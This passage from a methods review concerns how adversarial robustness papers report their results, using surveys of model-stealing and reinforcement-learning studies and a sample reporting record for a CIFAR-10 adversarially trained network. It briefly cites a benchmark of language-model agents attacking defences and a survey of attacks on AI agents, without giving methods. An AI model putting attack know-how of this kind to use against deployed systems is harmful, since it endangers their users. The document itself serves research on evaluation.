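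Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed a closer relative of the robustness literature. In a model stealing attack, someone sends many inputs to a model (the target) and trains a copy (the substitute) on its answers. The attacker can then use the copy to make adversarial examples for the original. The review covers 47 papers on stealing image classifiers:

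| Practice | Papers out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Attacked a model trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 45 |
| Attacked a model trained on CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| Left out at least some information about the target model | 6 |
| Said whether the target started from pretrained weights | 7 |
| Said whether the substitute started from pretrained weights | 18 |

Most of these papers used two or four datasets, but they chose them from the same short list, and none studied a vision transformer. Attacks generally worked better against MNIST classifiers than against classifiers for harder datasets. One attack that used random noise as its queries worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10.

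Oliynyk and colleagues then grouped the papers by the attacker's assumed knowledge of the target's data, architecture and outputs. They argue that only papers in the same group can be compared fairly, and the largest group contained at most 11 papers, less than a quarter of the total. They had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments, because few papers stated a threat model and some of those that did tested a different one.

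Twelve of the papers measured how often adversarial examples transferred from the stolen copy to the original. Their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 can turn any picture grey, and two of the twelve papers included budgets at least that large. A transfer rate measured at 0.5 can't be compared with one measured at 0.03. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the budget may affect the score more than the stealing method does.

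Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) report in *RoAd-RL* that most robustness studies in reinforcement learning use their own code and differ in attack settings, budgets, measures and reporting, but they give no counts. They propose a shared software library, which they tested with 192 combinations of attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated motorway. They say they chose the lander because it has sensitive dynamics and only eight observed numbers, and the motorway because it has 25 numbers describing the traffic. Results varied substantially between the two tasks, and some defences did more harm than the attacks.

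Shared defaults don't guarantee comparable or strong tests, though. The library limits changes by the L-infinity norm for agents that choose from a list of actions and by the L2 norm for agents with continuous controls. With 25 observed numbers and a budget of 0.05, the first rule permits changes with an L2 length of up to 0.25, five times what the second permits. An agent of the second kind could look more robust simply because its attacker was allowed smaller changes. The default PGD attack takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Starting from the original input, it can use the full budget only if every step goes in the same direction. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used in training could cover 1.75 times the budget.

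Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, analysed nine sources on how to evaluate robustness. Seven were computational experiments or benchmarks, and none was a field study of attacks on systems in use. Nine hand-picked sources can't show what is typical, but one illustrates the problem of untested architectures. It proposes a robustness score that is about 30 times faster than running attacks but had been validated only on convolutional networks. Talluri compared the score with AutoAttack and found a rank correlation of at least 0.81, which means both methods ranked about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. The comparison used the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so it adds little evidence about other data.

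Talluri also lists five contradictions among the nine sources and considers them irreconcilable. At least one seems to come from missing statements of scope. It is between the fast score for image classifiers and a benchmark of language-model agents that try to break defences. In that benchmark, one agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of tasks with real code, while another succeeded on 54% and 21%. The reversed ranking is a good warning about simplified test sets, but it doesn't contradict a finding about convolutional classifiers, and nobody would think it did if both papers had specified which systems their claims covered.

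Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, show how to write such a statement. They reviewed 66 studies of attacks on AI agents and looked more closely at 22 that had released code, data or other materials. Most of the evidence came from systems with a single agent. They write that their findings "describe the selected corpus rather than establish gaps across all empirical research". They also warn against using the 22 studies to estimate how often researchers release materials, because they selected those studies for having released them.

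These surveys show that researchers in neighbouring fields often omit information that readers need to compare results. None of the surveys counts how many robustness papers use a single architecture and dataset.

### A one-page reporting record

The table below combines the attack items from the 2019 checklist with the questions about scope from the other standards. Its entries describe a published result from a single setting, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The entries on the dataset's peculiarities and the scope of the claim also draw on later research.

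| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and its type | Adversarial training can produce a network that resists many small changes (existence) |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10: 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images |
| Pixel range and preprocessing | 0 to 255. The attacker changes the raw pixels, and the network then standardises each image |
| Architecture | ResNet with layers ten times the usual width, no pretraining |
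| Training recipe | PGD with 7 steps of size 2, SGD with momentum, 80,000 batches of 128 images, random crops and flips |
| Threat model | White-box, untargeted, L-infinity budget of 8 |
| Evaluation attack | PGD with 20 steps |
| Clean accuracy | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 45.8% |
| Lowest figure from later attacks | 44.04%, on RobustBench |
| Accuracy at other budgets | Plotted in the paper for L-infinity and L2 |
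| Margin from the choice of test images | Plus or minus 1.0 point |
| Training runs behind the score | One, so no estimate of the variation between seeds |
| Code and weights | Public |
| Why this dataset | Standard, and small enough for adversarial training |
| How the dataset is unusual | Tiny images, ten classes, and many mid-grey pixel values that an attacker can push either way |
| Where the result should hold | Similar convolutional networks on small everyday photographs, at budgets up to 8 |
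| Where it is untested | Transformers, large photographs, other kinds of data |

The row on pixel range is easy to overlook, but a budget can't be interpreted without its units. Many programs rescale colour values so that their standard deviation is 1. On CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation is about a quarter of the pixel range, this makes every value about four times as large. An evaluator who applies a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) to the rescaled values is testing only about 2/255 on the original scale, so the network will look much more robust than it is.

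The record should include the dataset's unusual features, because pixel values alone can change robust accuracy a great deal, as Ding and colleagues showed with saturated photographs. Someone who wants to use the method on scanned documents or medical images could learn more from that entry than from the accuracy figures.

The margin of 1.0 point does not account for the strength of the attack. The later attack lowered the score by 1.8 points on the same test images, so the stronger attack caused the drop, not chance in the choice of images.

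Durgule's Fashion-MNIST experiment differs from this record in dataset, architecture and budget. Even its smaller budget is more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget used here, so the scores of 72.98% on Fashion-MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 don't show which training method is better.

Papers could also include a file that records, for each test image, whether the model classified it correctly under every attack. For 10,000 images, the file would take up little more than a kilobyte. Other researchers could use it to compare their own model with the published one image by image. When the weights are public, as they are here, anyone can recreate the file.

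### What the items cost

Researchers already know their pixel range, training recipe, attack settings and number of runs, so they only need to write these down. They can calculate the margin from the test images with one formula. Explaining the choice of dataset and the scope of the claim takes more thought but no computing.

The other items vary widely in how much computation they require. Training the network in the record took 80,000 batches of 128 images, with about eight gradient computations per image, or roughly 82 million gradient computations in total. The next table compares other work with that figure.

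| Work | Gradient computations | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 20 steps on all test images | 0.2 million | 0.2% |
| PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts | 10 million | 12% |
| The same at eight budgets | 80 million | 98% |
| Four more seeds | 328 million | 400% |
| A grid of five architectures and five datasets | 2 billion | 2,500% |

A strong standard attack takes much less compute than training. Evaluators can reduce the compute needed for the full accuracy curve by skipping images on which the attack has already succeeded at a smaller perturbation budget, or by using a minimum-norm attack. They can also attack 1,000 images instead of 10,000, which cuts compute by 90% and raises the margin of error to about 3 percentage points.

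Adaptive attacks require skill more than computing power, and the table doesn't include them. Authors have little incentive to attack their own defences well, and few other people do it for them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one re-evaluated earlier ones. Releasing code and weights makes re-evaluation easier.

Many groups lack the compute for the last row of the table, which assumes that every run takes the same amount. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the training set has about 25 times as many images. Requiring every paper to include ImageNet would favour large companies and might stop small groups from publishing useful counterexamples, which need only one setting.

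To test generality with less compute, researchers who propose an explanation can often use published robust models instead of training their own. They can also alter one feature of a small dataset, as Ding and colleagues did, which takes one training run per version.

A longer checklist can also become a formality. NeurIPS tries to prevent this by accepting "no" if authors justify it, and by telling reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Yes-or-no answers are still easy to give without doing what the checklist asks about. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) tested a language model that checked authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist, and found that invented justifications could raise the model's ratings. Entries such as "PGD, 20 steps, 45.8%" are harder to fake, because anyone with the weights can rerun the attack and check the number.
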